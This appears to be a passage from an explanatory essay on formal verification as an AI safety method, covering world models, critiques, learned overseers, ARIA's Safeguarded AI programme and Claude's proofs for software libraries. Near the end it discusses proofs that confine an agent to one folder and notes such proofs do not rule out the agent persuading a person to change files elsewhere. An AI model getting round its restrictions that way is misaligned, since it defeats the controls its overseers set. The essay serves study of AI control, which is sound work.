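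Level 2 is meant to address the tendency of learned models to be confidently wrong in new situations. Developers would keep many candidate theories instead of training a single model, and weight each theory by how well it explains the data. Where the theories' predictions differ, the combined model is uncertain, and the verifier can take that into account. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so developers would have to approximate it.

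Level 4 would require an immense amount of computation, and physics alone would not be enough. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to learn from observation.

Level 5 avoids the risk of leaving something out, but for images it brings back the problem of noise. It suits requirements such as monotonicity in loan decisions.

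### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that the approach can give strong guarantees about the real world. Formal verification works by deduction from complete rules, but physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete rules in symbolic form. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about initial conditions, which would be very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades.

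The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology and estimates that one kind of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

A second objection is that, as with generators, the proof cannot show that the model matches the world, even if the model is very precise. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They suggest extending the proofs to the hardware and using sensors and processors that reveal tampering. That would close the known gaps, but the proofs would still depend on a model of the hardware.

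Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved safety over n steps, then the system is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The braking system discussed earlier makes 20 decisions per second, or 1,200 per minute. If ε is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only a 30% probability of safety over a minute. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.9% over a minute and 93% over an hour. Establishing ε requires comparing the model with reality, which takes very many runs when ε is that small.

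They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong, while a plan has to succeed in only one way and the system can correct it while carrying it out.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then challenge the assumptions, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

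### Conservative models and narrow domains

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions each person might take and proving safety for all of them, without predicting which one the person will choose. Such a model can be simple and still cover real behaviour, but the system may have to be very cautious to pass verification.

Suppose that a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's lane, and that the model allows people to run in any direction at up to 5 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in the lane after 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes as hard as the one in the earlier proofs needs about 12 metres to stop. If the pedestrian starts running when the car is between 6 and 12 metres away, the car can neither stop in time nor get past first. Ignoring reaction time and the length of the car, it is safe only at speeds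 up to

v = 0.4 × 15.86 = 6.3 metres per second,

or 23 km/h. The car would have to slow down that much for everybody standing near the kerb. To allow faster driving, the engineers would have to assume that people rarely run into the road, and the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

Another reply is to start with narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues say one of the easier targets is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the machine has to compare sequences of letters, which needs no model of disease. They also describe a more ambitious version that rejects any sequence somebody could use to harm human health. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, so the objection about biology is much stronger.

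Dalrymple and colleagues also propose limiting how long a guarantee has to last. The verifier could approve a system for a fixed period, after which the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. During that period, a monitor would check whether observations still agreed with the world model, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not. This approach makes the proof easier, but for camera images it relies on monitors that do not yet work reliably.

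### A learned overseer as the specification

The specification is also hard to write, since "harm" is no easier to define than "pedestrian". In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested using a learned model instead of a definition. An overseer, such as a person with AI assistance, would judge whether the system's output for a given input was catastrophic. Developers would train a model to predict these judgements, then try to prove that the system never produces an output that the model classifies as catastrophic.

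The model of the overseer is needed only during verification, so it can be much slower than the system. But the slow model has to be reliable, which leads to the same regress as with trained stop-sign detectors. People can judge only a small sample of cases, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest.

Christiano responded by proposing to build up trust in stages. Developers would begin with a narrow range of questions on which they could trust a model of the overseer. They would then combine many uses of that model into a more capable overseer, which they would use to verify the next system. Christiano thought that none of his suggestions, including this one, was satisfactory by itself, so they would have to work alongside other methods.

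The overseer provides the property Φ but doesn't specify the input set X. But a very large X is more reasonable if Φ only rules out catastrophes. No label is correct for an image of noise, yet developers can still require that an agent do nothing catastrophic when it receives one. The model of the overseer then also has to classify outputs on noise correctly, or the proof may hold even though some of those outputs are catastrophic.

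### The Safeguarded AI programme

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work while a "gatekeeper" let it act only with a mathematical guarantee. The programme would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs, and train AI systems to work with them.

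The programme has since cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), its leadership explained that it expected AI developers to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went to tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

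The tools are meant to handle systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. They include a common mathematical language for modelling these systems and a database in which many AI agents can develop proofs in parallel. The database will also store certificates such as the function V in the drone benchmark, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

A third part is software that helps people write and audit the models. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The software should therefore show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest having AI find cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant. This could catch many mistakes that are easy to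 recognise but hard to think of. It is less likely to help when the AI and its reviewers overlook the same thing.

ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code on Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. Ammann still lists physical systems such as power grids and medical devices as possible applications. The early emphasis on software makes sense because the environment of software is much easier to describe than that of a physical system.

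### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that software proofs had become much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

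The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test calls the library through a small program called a harness. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements of the form

for every input x under 64 MB, the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

Claude wrote the proofs in the formal language Rocq, and Rocq's small core program checked them. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

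The input set is far larger than any image set discussed so far, since the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. But it is easy to describe, and nobody has to separate realistic files from noise, because an attacker can send any sequence of bytes and the program should not crash on any of them. The world model is also well defined. It consists of a fixed amount of memory, a model of how Linux behaves, and a RISC-V processor, whose instructions have exact published meanings.

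Even so, the proofs don't show that the libraries are free of bugs. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that each harness covers only one way of using a library. If a harness opens a file, reads it once and closes it, the proof can be valid while the library still fails in an application that reads the file twice or closes it early. *Pre-QED* therefore introduces harnesses that model every legal use, and has released them for 29 libraries as open challenges. So the relevant inputs have to be specified even for ordinary software, although programmers can usually work out which uses are legal from the library's code and documentation.

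Where a complete specification exists, proofs can establish more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, conforms to the published standard. Most software has no such document. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the gaps that *Pre-QED* found support their claim.

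### Cheaper proofs for perception and open-ended agents

AI could reduce the work of building a world model for perception. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which people can read and audit more easily than a trained generator. An AI system might write a detailed street simulator this way, with separate rules for rain, shadows and worn paint. Comparing a simulator with real photographs and verifying a large one would still be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect parts of a self-driving car's world model to be learned from data.

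Software proofs may have a more immediate use in restricting agents. Suppose an agent runs inside a program meant to stop it from changing files outside one folder. The agent's commands are the program's inputs, so a proof can cover every possible command without a model of the agent's behaviour or a definition of harm. The proof does need an accurate model of the computer, and it doesn't rule out the agent persuading somebody to change the files.

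Many useful agents also have to send messages, buy things or give advice. A proof can guarantee limits on whom an agent writes to or how much it spends. But whether medical advice will harm a patient depends on the patient's body and on what the patient does with the advice, so a proof that the advice is safe would again need a model of both. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't treat it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to such tasks would struggle to compete with generally capable AI.
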